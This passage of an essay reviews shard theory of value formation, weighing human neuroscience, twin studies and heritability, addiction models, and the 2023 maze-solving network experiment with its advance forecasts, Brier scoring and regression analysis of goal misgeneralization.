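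If people can't observe how their values formed, Chan's failure to recognize shards in himself is also weak evidence about whether he has them. Pope allowed that introspection is some evidence, as long as nobody takes it literally. He said ChatGPT's descriptions of how it thinks are often wrong but still help people work out how it does. On that approach, a self-report is behavior to explain, and shard theory would gain support if it could predict who will report competing urges and in which situations.

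### People as the only working example

Proponents have a good argument for keeping the human examples. In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, which opens the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner and Pope argue that researchers should have some evidence that a line of work leads somewhere before they take it up. One popular exercise is to design an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, and nobody knows whether it has a neat solution. But some people care about diamonds, and some process made them care, so there is certainly a process to discover. Turner says he used to dismiss people as a pile of evolutionary hacks with little to teach about AI, and that researchers who still do so rarely ask how they know it.

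The argument is a good reason to study people, but not to trust what they say about where their values came from, since researchers can also observe them, change their circumstances and follow them for years.

Billions of people also provide less evidence than billions of independent cases would, because they have so much in common. Nearly everyone who learns from rewards also imitates others, is told what to value, and grows up among people about as powerful as they are. According to *Shard theory is it true for humans*, most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. One reader of the main essay thought that people learn to cooperate because others can push back, and doubted that this would carry over to a much more powerful machine. Turner answered that only the resulting reinforcement events matter, and that developers can supply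 those to an AI directly. He may be right, but ordinary human lives can't show whether he is, because the rewards and the rough equality of power nearly always occur together.

Dogs learn from rewards and live in the same homes as people, but according to the review, a dog with a person's experiences would probably still end up with quite different values. If so, values depend on something about the learner as well as on rewards and experiences.

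### Why someone turns down heroin

A reader of the main essay asked to see its explanations of behavior alongside ones that don't involve shards. Turner's drug example is good for this comparison. Suppose someone who has never taken heroin is offered some, believes it would feel wonderful, and says no.

According to shard theory, a working parent who has never tried heroin has no heroin shard, because the drug has never rewarded them. They do have shards for their children, their work and perhaps their health. Their world model predicts that heroin would damage all of these and might leave them caring about little except the drug, so the active shards favor refusing it.

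A fixed-goal model with foresight doesn't need any of this. Suppose that the person wants only as much well-being as possible over a lifetime. Let $G$ be the extra well-being from the first month on the drug, $c$ the loss in every later month, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that says how much next month counts compared with this one. The person refuses if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t c = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} > G.$$

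If the benefit of the first month is 20 times the harm of each later month, the person refuses whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.952. Someone who discounts the future more heavily accepts, and someone who misjudges the harm may accept too. A reader gave Turner roughly this explanation, adding that uncertainty about health and the law would put off anyone cautious. If this explanation is right, the refusal doesn't show that the person cares about anything besides pleasure, because addiction could also reduce their lifetime pleasure.

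An account based on innate drives can be simpler still. People may be born with a fear of bodily harm, a capacity for disgust and a concern for what others think of them. The needle, the squalor or the prospect of disgrace triggers one of these, and the person refuses. This account partly overlaps with shard theory. Byrnes, for example, thinks the disgust reaction is inborn but that people learn much of what triggers it.

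A parenting shard, a calculation about future well-being and an inborn attachment to one's children would each make the refusal likely, so it barely changes the odds between them. The person's own explanation wouldn't help much either, because "I thought of my kids" fits all three equally well.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts come apart when something changes that matters to only one of them. In this table, the fixed goal is lifetime well-being.

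| Observation | Shard theory | Fixed goal with foresight | Innate drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user moves away from the places and people linked to the drug, while its price and risks stay the same. | Craving drops a lot. | Little changes. | Little changes, unless the new place is less stressful. |
| A clinic pays users to abstain in one setting, then stops paying. | Some abstinence lasts, mostly in similar settings. | Use returns when the payments end. | Use returns when the payments end. |
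| A harmless, socially accepted drug would make a keen chess player happier but end their interest in chess. | The player is reluctant. | The player takes it. | The player takes it, unless it causes fear or disgust. |
| People with very different histories of reward meet the drug for the first time. | Reactions depend on history. | Reactions are alike if the expected consequences are. | Reactions are mostly alike. |

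Some evidence already exists on what happens when users move. Lee Robins (1993), in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, reported on American soldiers who became addicted to heroin during the war. Only 5% were addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12% within three years, although about half had used heroin again. Shard theory fits this well, because home had few of the cues that surrounded the drug in Vietnam. But heroin was also harder to get at home, family and employers disapproved, and the fear and boredom of the war were over, so the other accounts can explain part of the drop in addiction.

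Addiction is also hard to explain with the fixed-goal model when the goal is pleasure. According to *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014), addicts may want a drug intensely without liking it or expecting pleasure from it, and often relapse long after withdrawal has ended. An agent that chose whatever promised the most pleasure would not behave this way. Shard theory can explain the behavior, since past reward may have strengthened the drug-seeking whether or not the person now expects to enjoy the drug. An innate account in which the drug acts directly on an inborn system for wanting can explain it too.

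The clinic would give the cleanest comparison, because researchers could randomly choose which users to pay and in which setting. They could use urine tests to measure drug use in that setting and elsewhere, during the payments and for months afterwards, without asking anyone why they had stopped.

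## How to check the premises about the human brain

The human version of shard theory assumes that the brain learns from reward, that it learns by predicting its inputs, and that most of the cortex starts out roughly random. Turner considers these assumptions the best place to attack the theory. Neuroscientists have studied all three for decades, so a reader can check them without first defining a shard. The evidence is strongest for reward learning and most mixed for the claim about the cortex.

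### Reward and dopamine

The standard account of reward in the brain comes largely from recordings of monkeys drinking juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine signal a reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The usual formula for the error at time $t$ is

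$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the reward the animal expects from situation $s$ onward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later reward, which is close to 1 over a few seconds. An unexpected drop of juice worth 1 gives an error of 1, and the neurons fire. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the neurons fire at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1 and firing drops below its usual rate.

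Shard theory depends on something like this shift from juice to light, because it relies on learned reinforcers to explain how people who start with rewards like sugar come to value friendship. There is also evidence that the dopamine signal causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) switched on rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the new cue anyway.

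Researchers dispute the details. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals look back from an important event to find what caused it, and that dopamine reflects this backward search. Their mouse data fit this model better than the standard one. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Lechen Qian and colleagues reported mouse data that conflict with the backward-looking model. The standard model could explain their results if it also represented the waiting time between trials. This dispute is mostly about credit assignment, and shard theory is compatible with either model because reward changes later behavior in both.

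*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues, 2025) fits the theory less well. Mice learned to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one part of the striatum, a region that helps select actions, dopamine signaled how unexpected the mouse's action was, regardless of the action's value. Such a signal would strengthen an action in a given context just because the animal keeps repeating it. Reward may therefore contribute less to some context-dependent habits than shard theory says.

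These experiments measured responses to lights, sounds and levers. They don't show that the brain can pick out a thought such as "my friends would be fun to see" and strengthen it, which the pizza example requires.

### Prediction in the cortex

In *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (2012), Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener had mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the picture. Some neurons in visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch between the running and the still image. In *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes the Functional Development of Mouse Visual Cortex* (2017), Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Keller raised mice whose movements had no connection to what they saw. Those mice had weaker mismatch responses, so the brain's predictions about what it will see during movement depend on experience.

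*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) provides the human evidence closest to Pope's comparison with language models. Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a podcast, and found that the patients' brain activity contained information about the next word before they heard it. But in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth doubted that brains and language models resemble each other because both aim to predict words. They found that the parts of a model that predicted the next word best were not the parts that best matched the brain.

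We can be fairly confident that the cortex makes predictions. Pope needs the stronger claim that the cortex learns mainly by predicting, which is still an open question.

### The cortex before experience

Genes determine much of the layout of the cortex. In *Neocortex Patterning by the Secreted Signaling Molecule FGF8* (2001), Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove moved the boundaries between cortical areas in mice by changing where the embryo made a single protein.

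What an area of the cortex does depends heavily on its input. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. Once grown, the ferrets responded to light through that pathway as if they saw it. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro and colleagues had caretakers wear welding masks so that monkeys grew up without seeing a face. The monkeys lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, although their basic map of the visual field was normal. Faces are a good candidate for a category that a social animal would have from birth, so this result supports the assumption. But it supports only a cortex with a built-in layout and learned contents, which is a much weaker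 claim than that the cortex starts out "random".

### Miller's objection from heredity

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that shard theory was close to a blank-slate theory. He didn't think shard theory's inborn sugar circuit refuted this, because even the strictest behaviorists accepted a few inborn rewards.

His evidence was heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications on twins, which found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Political values and the main personality traits are both about 40% heritable, and he listed studies that found genetic influence on moral and religious values too. He also cited brain-imaging studies in which genes affected the wiring and insulation of nerve fibers throughout the cortex. In one,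 genes influenced the connections among 39 cortical regions more than shared family environment did.

Turner replied that genes can influence a trait without coding for it. Mathematical skill is heritable, for example, but our ancestors were not under selection pressure to do algebra. Genes might instead affect the brain regions later used for mathematics, by setting how fast they learn or the statistics of their early wiring. He also didn't see why heritable insulation would imply an inherited circuit for recognizing dogs. Pope added that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

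Byrnes made the same point with an artificial network for recognizing images. Before training, an engineer decides which layers connect and makes the network process neighboring pixels together. The connection strengths are still random, and the network has to learn from data what a cat looks like. He thinks the cortex similarly has an inborn large-scale wiring diagram and random fine detail.

A small calculation shows why heritability can't settle the matter. Take people who have all eaten dessert, and let how much each one values it be $v = g + e$. Here $g$ is an inherited sensitivity to sugar, with a variance of 4 across people, and $e$ is the effect of experience, with a variance of 6 and no correlation with $g$. Then

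$$h^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(e)} = \frac{4}{4+6} = 40\%.$$

Nobody in this example inherits a love of dessert, only a stronger or weaker response to sugar.

Miller also thought that, if shard theory were right, heritability should fall with age as experience accumulates. It often rises instead. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes expected a rise, because people take time to find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. A child with an inherited leaning towards authoritarian politics, for instance, won't show it before hearing the arguments. In the dessert example, suppose the effect of sensitivity adds up over time, so that $v = tg + e$. Heritability is then $4t^2/(4t^2+6)$, which rises from 14% at $t=0.5$ to 40% at $t=1$ and 73% at $t=2$, although the same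 genes are at work throughout.

These replies work, but they have a cost. A theory that is comfortable with almost any heritability gets no support from heritability either.

### Twins and sensitive dependence

Twin studies are a more serious problem for Turner's statement that a person's values depend sensitively on past reinforcement. Children in the same home eat the same meals, and the same parents praise and scold them. If values were sensitive to those events, growing up together should make children more alike than their genes alone would.

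In the dessert example, suppose siblings share half the variance that comes from experience. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.7, fraternal twins at 0.5 and adopted siblings at 0.3. If siblings share none of it, the correlations would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0. According to Miller, most traits look like the second case, because shared family environment typically has negligible effects. He slightly overstates this. The 2015 analysis he cited, by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, attributed an average of about 17% of the variance to shared environment, which is still small given how much of their childhood siblings spend in the same family.

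Turner could reply that the events that matter are ones siblings don't share, such as a chance friendship, or ones they understood differently. If so, accidents shape values more than the rewards parents choose. Parents are the closest human equivalent of a developer who sets a reward schedule, so this reply makes it harder to believe that developers can reliably shape values through reward. But Byrnes has pointed out that parents can't reach their children's reward circuits or read their thoughts, so developers may do better.

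Twin studies also mostly compare families within one culture. If every family in a study teaches its children not to steal, the study can't measure the effect of that teaching. Home matters more at some ages than at others. In *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time* (2009), Peter Hatemi and colleagues found that shared environment explained much of the similarity in teenage twins' politics, while genetic influence appeared only around the age when people leave home. Shard theory can explain this, because leaving home removes both the parents' approval and the setting where it had an effect, but so can the simpler idea that teenagers repeat what their parents say.

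### Values that arrive without reinforcement

A value that appears before any reward could have produced it would be better evidence than any correlation. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) came close in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Their rats learned to avoid a lever that signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt while they needed it.

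An animal can want an object for reasons other than past reward. A reader who accepts Pope's appeal to inborn circuitry for salt should ask what else such circuitry covers, and whether any of it is social.

Fear of snakes is an intermediate case. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys acting frightened. The viewers learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers, even though the videos had been edited to show the same frightened reaction to both. The monkeys needed experience to acquire the fear, but their genes biased what they learned from it. This is consistent with a mild form of shard theory, for instance if inborn attention to snake-like shapes helps monkeys learn the fear, but not with a form in which only rewards and their timing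 matter.

### Can genes attach a value to a learned concept?

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes could not directly build most abstract values, even if evolution favored them. The argument starts with a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees, but before training nobody knows where in the network it will be or what form it will take, so the programmer can't write code in advance that connects to it. The same problem applies to genes and a concept such as death. Genes must specify their circuits before the person has learned the concept, and it probably forms in different neurons in different people.

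Genes can build circuits that respond to sensory input, because nerve cells from the eye are in predictable places. Turner readily accepted an inborn detector for cute faces that triggers reward, but he doubted that genes could build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about their family, about cheating on a partner, or about another person's higher status. He thought these values must form indirectly, from simpler rewards and learning. His argument requires only that the locations of concepts be unpredictable, so it could survive if the first assumption, that the cortex is random, turned out to be too strong.

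Miller objected that genes build a spine without access to a finished one, so they could build a fear of death the same way. Turner agreed that evolution produces animals that avoid dying, but he was asking what the genes build during development. A fear of death would have to connect to a learned idea, which is more variable than anything a spine has to connect to.

A fixed circuit could find a concept if that concept formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner thought blind people ruled this out, because their brains are organized so differently that the circuit would target the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. Later evidence weakens this argument. N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, had people blind from birth feel 3D-printed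 faces. A patch of cortex responded selectively to the faces, in about the same location as in sighted people. Locations are evidently more predictable than Turner supposed, although locating a patch of that size is much less precise than locating a specific set of neurons for "my sister".

The strongest objections came from readers of *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, noted that animals had systems for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its concepts become tied to those older systems. People can feel this connection when they imagine a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon. Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed this process, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

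Jacob Cannell, who has written on the brain as a general learning machine, proposed that a crude inborn detector can guide learning during a critical period, after which the animal relies on what it has learned. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that keeps moving nearby, which is nearly always its parent, and then learns to recognize that parent in detail. Chicks that attach to a person or a glider show how crude the detector is. Pope and Turner accept the example of imprinting because it begins with something the chick can see. Another reader suggested crude detectors for social values. Turner asked what detector could pick out being cheated, and he could think of some candidates but didn't find them plausible.

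Another reader thought that genes could specify a concept by rough examples and select whichever neurons respond to all of them. For death, the examples might be what follows severe illness and what leaves other animals powerless. Pope answered that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, which is odd if the fear of death is inborn.

Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then 3% after reading about a 1950s critique of the concept of instinct. None of these changes came from a new experiment, so the figures are best read as his opinion. His argument makes a long list of hard-wired abstract values unlikely, but it doesn't show that simple rewards are enough to explain human values. Kulveit's and Cannell's mechanisms are also indirect, and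 they would let genes control values much more tightly than a sugar detector does.

One reader proposed, as a test, looking for a gene whose only visible effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would mean that genes can finely control a single abstract value, even if only indirectly. Miller himself summarizes the genetics by saying that thousands of variants influence each trait and each variant influences many traits. This supports Turner's view only weakly, since height also depends on thousands of variants.

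### Conditioning and conscious control

Chan asked for someone with a background in psychology or neuroscience to look at the theory. The fullest response is *Shard theory is it true for humans*, from June 2024. Rishika Bose wrote it as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, after an undergraduate degree in cognitive science. It usefully compares the theory with textbook psychology, but it isn't an expert assessment.

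Bose finds the best support for the theory in conditioning, in which animals learn to respond to whatever accompanied a reward. In one experiment Bose describes, people earned money for finding circles of certain colors. Those colors later caught their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. Past reward affected what people noticed even before they chose anything, which is close to what Pope says about shards.

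Bose thinks shard theory is missing top-down influence. Someone reaching for a juice box may stop when they remember that it belongs to a coworker or that they are on a diet. Conscious thought can connect experiences from different settings and make a person more coherent than a set of local habits would be. Bose also doubts that planning shards must win in the end, because people would hardly need diets if they did.

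Imaging work supports the idea that goals affect perception. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* scanned people's brains as they learned new rules and traced a route by which a frontal region that computes value, given the current goal, influences visual cortex. Proponents could answer that a diet is itself a shard and that planning was always part of the theory. But a person can adopt a diet because of an article, before it has brought any reward, and the theory says little about why such a plan would influence behavior.

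*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that borrows from both Byrnes and shard theory, proposes that human values are mainly concepts in language that people learn without reward, and that simple reinforcement learning then helps connect these concepts to behavior. The essay warns that much of this is speculative and probably wrong in places. If it's broadly right, reward does less to create human values than Pope and Turner think, and what people hear and read does more.

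### From brains to language models

The best AI systems do resemble brains, but only partly. Pope said on AXRP that there was a "startling degree of convergence" between the two, since both learn mostly by prediction and a little by reinforcement.

| Feature | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | All the senses, throughout life | Text, often with images or sound, mostly before reinforcement |
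| Source of reward | Inborn circuits that evolution shaped, plus learned reinforcers | Human ratings, other models or automatic checks that developers choose |
| Timing of reward | All through life | Mostly in later stages of training |
| How connections change | Local activity and chemicals such as dopamine; the full rule is unknown | A gradient that software computes for the whole network |
| Bodily needs | Hunger, pain and hormones change what is rewarding | None |
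| After training | Learning continues | The network's numbers usually stay fixed |

Pope thought the difference in timing was shrinking. He cited *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, 2023), which used preference scores from the start of training, and he called this essentially reinforcement learning throughout. But the study's most effective method trained the model to predict text together with a label for how acceptable it was, which is closer to prediction than to reinforcement learning. Developers have since made the reinforcement stage much larger, so "a little reinforcement" describes current models less well than it described models in 2023.

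People have brain systems that predict reward. A commenter on Bose's review argued that AI systems with good enough predictors of this kind would work out what reward is and make it their goal. Some training methods include a reward predictor, but developers normally use it only to compute updates, and the finished model doesn't consult it. If the commenter is right, making AI more like the brain would make Pope and Turner's conclusions about reward less reliable.

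Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the use of human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI abilities. Each generation of animals takes billions of learning steps during its lifetime, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits remains. AI training keeps what it learns in the same network from step to step, so Pope sees no reason to expect the leap that evolution produced. He is strict about other people's comparisons, and rightly requires the two processes to match in the features that the conclusion depends on.

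The brain comparison meets that standard when it is used only to show that something is possible, as in Turner's drug example. For the same reason, Turner can use evolution as a counterexample even though Pope rejects using it to make forecasts.

Pope's larger hope, that machines can get real values the way people did, depends on where the rewards come from. In people, they come from circuitry that evolution tuned over a very long time to produce social animals. His hope may also depend on bodily needs and on learning that never stops. Pope and Turner haven't shown that these differences between people and machines don't matter. Pope himself warned on AXRP that deep learning, in which he includes learning in the brain, is very hard to reason about by analogy. He could answer that no analogy is involved because brains and language models are two cases of one process, but that claim is itself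 in dispute.

Researchers can investigate that dispute directly because they can change a network's training one feature at a time. They could reward one group of networks from the start and give another group the same rewards only at the end, then compare what the two groups pursue in new situations. If the timing made no difference, critics would have one fewer reason to reject the comparison.

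## How to judge predictions made in advance: the maze experiment

An easier way to test shard theory on a machine is to write down predictions of how an existing network will behave in new situations, then check them. Turner and several colleagues did this in early 2023 with a network that guides a mouse through mazes. Some of their predictions were easy to check, but the verdict on others depended on who judged them.

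### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network for research on goal misgeneralization, published in 2022. It has 3.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and 15 convolutional layers, each of which combines information from neighboring parts of a picture. The network receives a view of the whole maze from above and picks the mouse's next step, with no memory of earlier moves. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches a piece of cheese. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, but during training the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. By the end of training, the mouse reached it nearly every time.

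When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it to the top-right corner. In a few mazes it does neither. The interesting mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In these, the mouse gets the cheese about 70% of the time.

Turner thinks that even this basic result is awkward for people who expect training to select whatever goal earns the most reward. If the cheese had always been in the corner square, "go to the corner" would have earned as much reward as "go to the cheese". But the cheese could be in any of 25 squares, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it, and the network still learned to head for the corner. Turner concluded that this refutes the most confident versions of the selection view. A reader asked whether anyone held such a view, since it implies that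 training would nearly always select a network that simply memorized its training data. The result therefore counts against a view that few people may hold.

### What the questionnaire asked

Turner's team recorded private predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. In early March 2023, after the first round of experiments but before publishing any results, Turner used *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to invite everyone else to forecast the results too. He promised to share them whether or not they confirmed his hunches. This matters because researchers tend to publish what worked, so readers who see only that will overestimate how often such methods work.

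Anyone with a copy of the network could settle some of the questions. The network estimates the future reward from each position. For one question, forecasters gave the probability that the network's preferred move would lead to the highest estimate at least 25% of the time, at least 50%, and so on up to 99.5%. A question in an appendix was whether the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was closer in a straight line, after accounting for other distances.

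Other questions were about the team's opinion. Forecasters had to give the chance that "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner, and the chance that "we will conclude" that retraining was a more promising way to change the mouse's behavior than editing the network. One forecaster filled in both blanks with "conclude what you want". Another question combined an exact threshold with a vague word: whether the team could "easily" send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.1% of the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

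One forecaster, who set their own terms, was 75% confident that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time by editing under 10% of the activations. When the forecaster asked about the result, Turner guessed about 50% success for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with around 11 of 32,768 activations changed. By those estimates, the forecast was wrong unless the team had to manage both corners. Turner had not run the statistics. He added that the team didn't have answers to all of its own questions, some of which he had included so that readers couldn't guess what the team had found.

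### Scoring a forecast

One question asked for probabilities over three descriptions of the network: it plans towards a single objective, it has several goals that depend on context, or it has something weirder. A standard way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score,

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to description $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the true description and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

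Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.1 to a single goal, 0.7 to several contextual goals and 0.2 to something else. If the network has several contextual goals, the score is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.14$. A forecaster who knows nothing and assigns a probability of one third to each description scores 0.67. This table also includes four forecasts that readers posted in reply to the questionnaire.

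| Forecast: single / several / something else | Score if single | Score if several | Score if something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 10 / 70 / 20% | 1.34 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Equal thirds | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reader: 10 / 60 / 30% | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Reader: 10 / 40 / 50% | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Reader: 10 / 20 / 70% | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Reader: 80 / 15 / 5% | 0.07 | 1.37 | 1.57 |

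The scores can't be final until someone says which description is true, and only Turner's team was in a position to do so. The team published its results on 11 March in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer were working under Turner in a training program for alignment researchers. They wrote that the network had not learned a single goal, which rules out the first description. But they also wrote that its goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", and that they had only recently noticed they were wrong to expect just those two. A strict judge could call that "something weirder". The team then turned the work into a research paper with the same title, which describes "multiple, context-dependent goals" (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

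The reader who gave 70% to something weirder therefore did either very well or very badly, depending on the judge. One reader anticipated this problem and wrote "depends on your definition" instead of a probability for several contextual goals. The team probably could not have avoided the problem completely without an exact definition of a shard. It could have reduced the problem by appointing an outside judge, or by replacing the question with a comparison of how well two fitted models predicted the mouse's choices in mazes not used to fit them.

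A reader suggested also recording the assumption behind each prediction and what to expect if that assumption is false. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can explain the failure away and keep their favorite assumptions.

### The test that Turner proposed beforehand

Before the project began, Turner proposed one behavioral experiment to test whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after controlling for path distance, the number of steps the mouse must walk.

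During training, the cheese was nearly always close to the mouse on the screen when the mouse had to choose between it and the corner. If shards respond most to familiar situations, cheese that is close on the screen should attract the mouse more strongly, even if walls make the path to it long. If the mouse just wanted to reach cheese as soon as possible, only the length of the path would matter.

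To test this, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_{\text{line}} + b_2 d_{\text{path}} + \dots)}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{line}}$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_{\text{path}}$ is the walking distance. A negative $b_1$ means that cheese farther away in a straight line is less attractive, even when the walk is equally long.

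Turner and colleagues fitted the formula to 8,000 mazes and tested it on another 2,000. With four measurements, it predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. The coefficient for straight-line distance was −0.62, as Turner had predicted, and for path distance it was −1.08. The cheese's distance from the top-right corner had the strongest influence, with a coefficient of −2.79.

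The fourth measurement, the distance from the decision square to the corner, had a positive coefficient (1.33), but the team had predicted a negative one. They had expected the mouse to be less likely to go for the cheese when it was far from the corner, because such places are less like those where it had found cheese in training. One reader thought the positive coefficient was natural, since a longer walk makes the corner less attractive. The team suspected a statistical artifact.

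Another reader warned that the measurements were correlated, which can make the coefficients misleading. The two distances to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. For two measurements with correlation $r$, the variance of each coefficient is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.785} \approx 4.7,$$

so the uncertainty about each coefficient is roughly twice what it would be without the correlation. In practice, the regression can shift weight from one distance to the other and predict almost equally well.

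Grietzer then redid the analysis with advice from a statistician. Of 10,000 new runs, 5,239 were in mazes with a decision square, and always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of those runs. Three measurements were still predictive: the two distances to the cheese, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. Together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The fourth measurement turned out to be an artifact, as the team had suspected.

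The results gave only weak support for the distance that Turner had predicted would matter. Removing either of the distances to the cheese lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, or 26 to 37 mazes out of 5,239. On a separate batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance didn't lower accuracy. Editing mazes by hand didn't settle the matter either. When the team lengthened the walk but kept the straight-line distance the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to head for the cheese. Mazes that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to build and gave mixed results.

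The team downgraded its evidence for the effect to "weak", and Turner said he would not, in hindsight, have made it a headline result. This was good practice, because the prediction was his own and the first analysis had confirmed it.

Mini and colleagues are more confident again in their paper from later that year. They write that the straight-line distance still predicts the mouse's choice after controlling for the path, and that visual closeness therefore activates the pursuit of cheese. They add that their behavioral findings are mostly consistent across more than a dozen other networks, trained with the cheese in different regions. These networks are the best reason to think that the effect is real. But it is probably small, and the batch in which it disappeared is a reason not to rely on it.

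### How surprising was the prediction?

Even a clear success would have been only weak evidence for shard theory, because people who weren't using the theory expected the same result. One reader who answered the questionnaire gave a 70% chance that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter. Another thought it would matter but path distance would not. That reader was reasoning from the network's design, in which information spreads across the image one small neighborhood at a time.

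Suppose the effect was 90% likely under shard theory and 70% likely based on general knowledge of such networks. The Bayes factor is then about 1.3, which raises the probability of shard theory from 50% to 56%, assuming we are certain the effect is real.

Turner has also said that, before he saw how the mouse behaved with the cheese in new places, he predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and seek cheese more strongly once there. That was broadly right, but several readers predicted much the same behavior from the training setup alone. One expected the mouse to generally go right and to turn towards the cheese when it was within about five squares.

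### What a simple goal would predict

The distances matter because a simple version of the fixed-goal model makes a definite prediction about them. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at $C$ and the corner at $K$, and discounts both by a factor $\gamma$ for each step it must walk. It goes for the cheese when

$$\gamma^{d_c} C > \gamma^{d_k} K, \quad\text{or}\quad d_c - d_k < \frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

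where $d_c$ and $d_k$ are the numbers of steps to the cheese and the corner. If the cheese is worth twice as much as the corner and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the mouse should choose the cheese whenever it is at most 13 steps farther away than the corner. Straight-line distance appears nowhere in the formula. Two mazes with the same step counts should produce the same choice, however their walls bend.

The real mouse doesn't follow this rule. The best evidence is that the cheese's distance from the corner affected the mouse's behavior, a result that held up in both analyses. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in another. A fixed value for cheese and a discount for walking can't easily explain this difference.

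A more complicated goal might. Grietzer and Turner suggested one themselves, and said that it deserved a fair shot although they were skeptical. On each turn, the mouse gets some value for being near the corner and a constant bonus if it is on the cheese. It discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. With $D(s_t)$ for the distance to the corner at time $t$, one way to write this is

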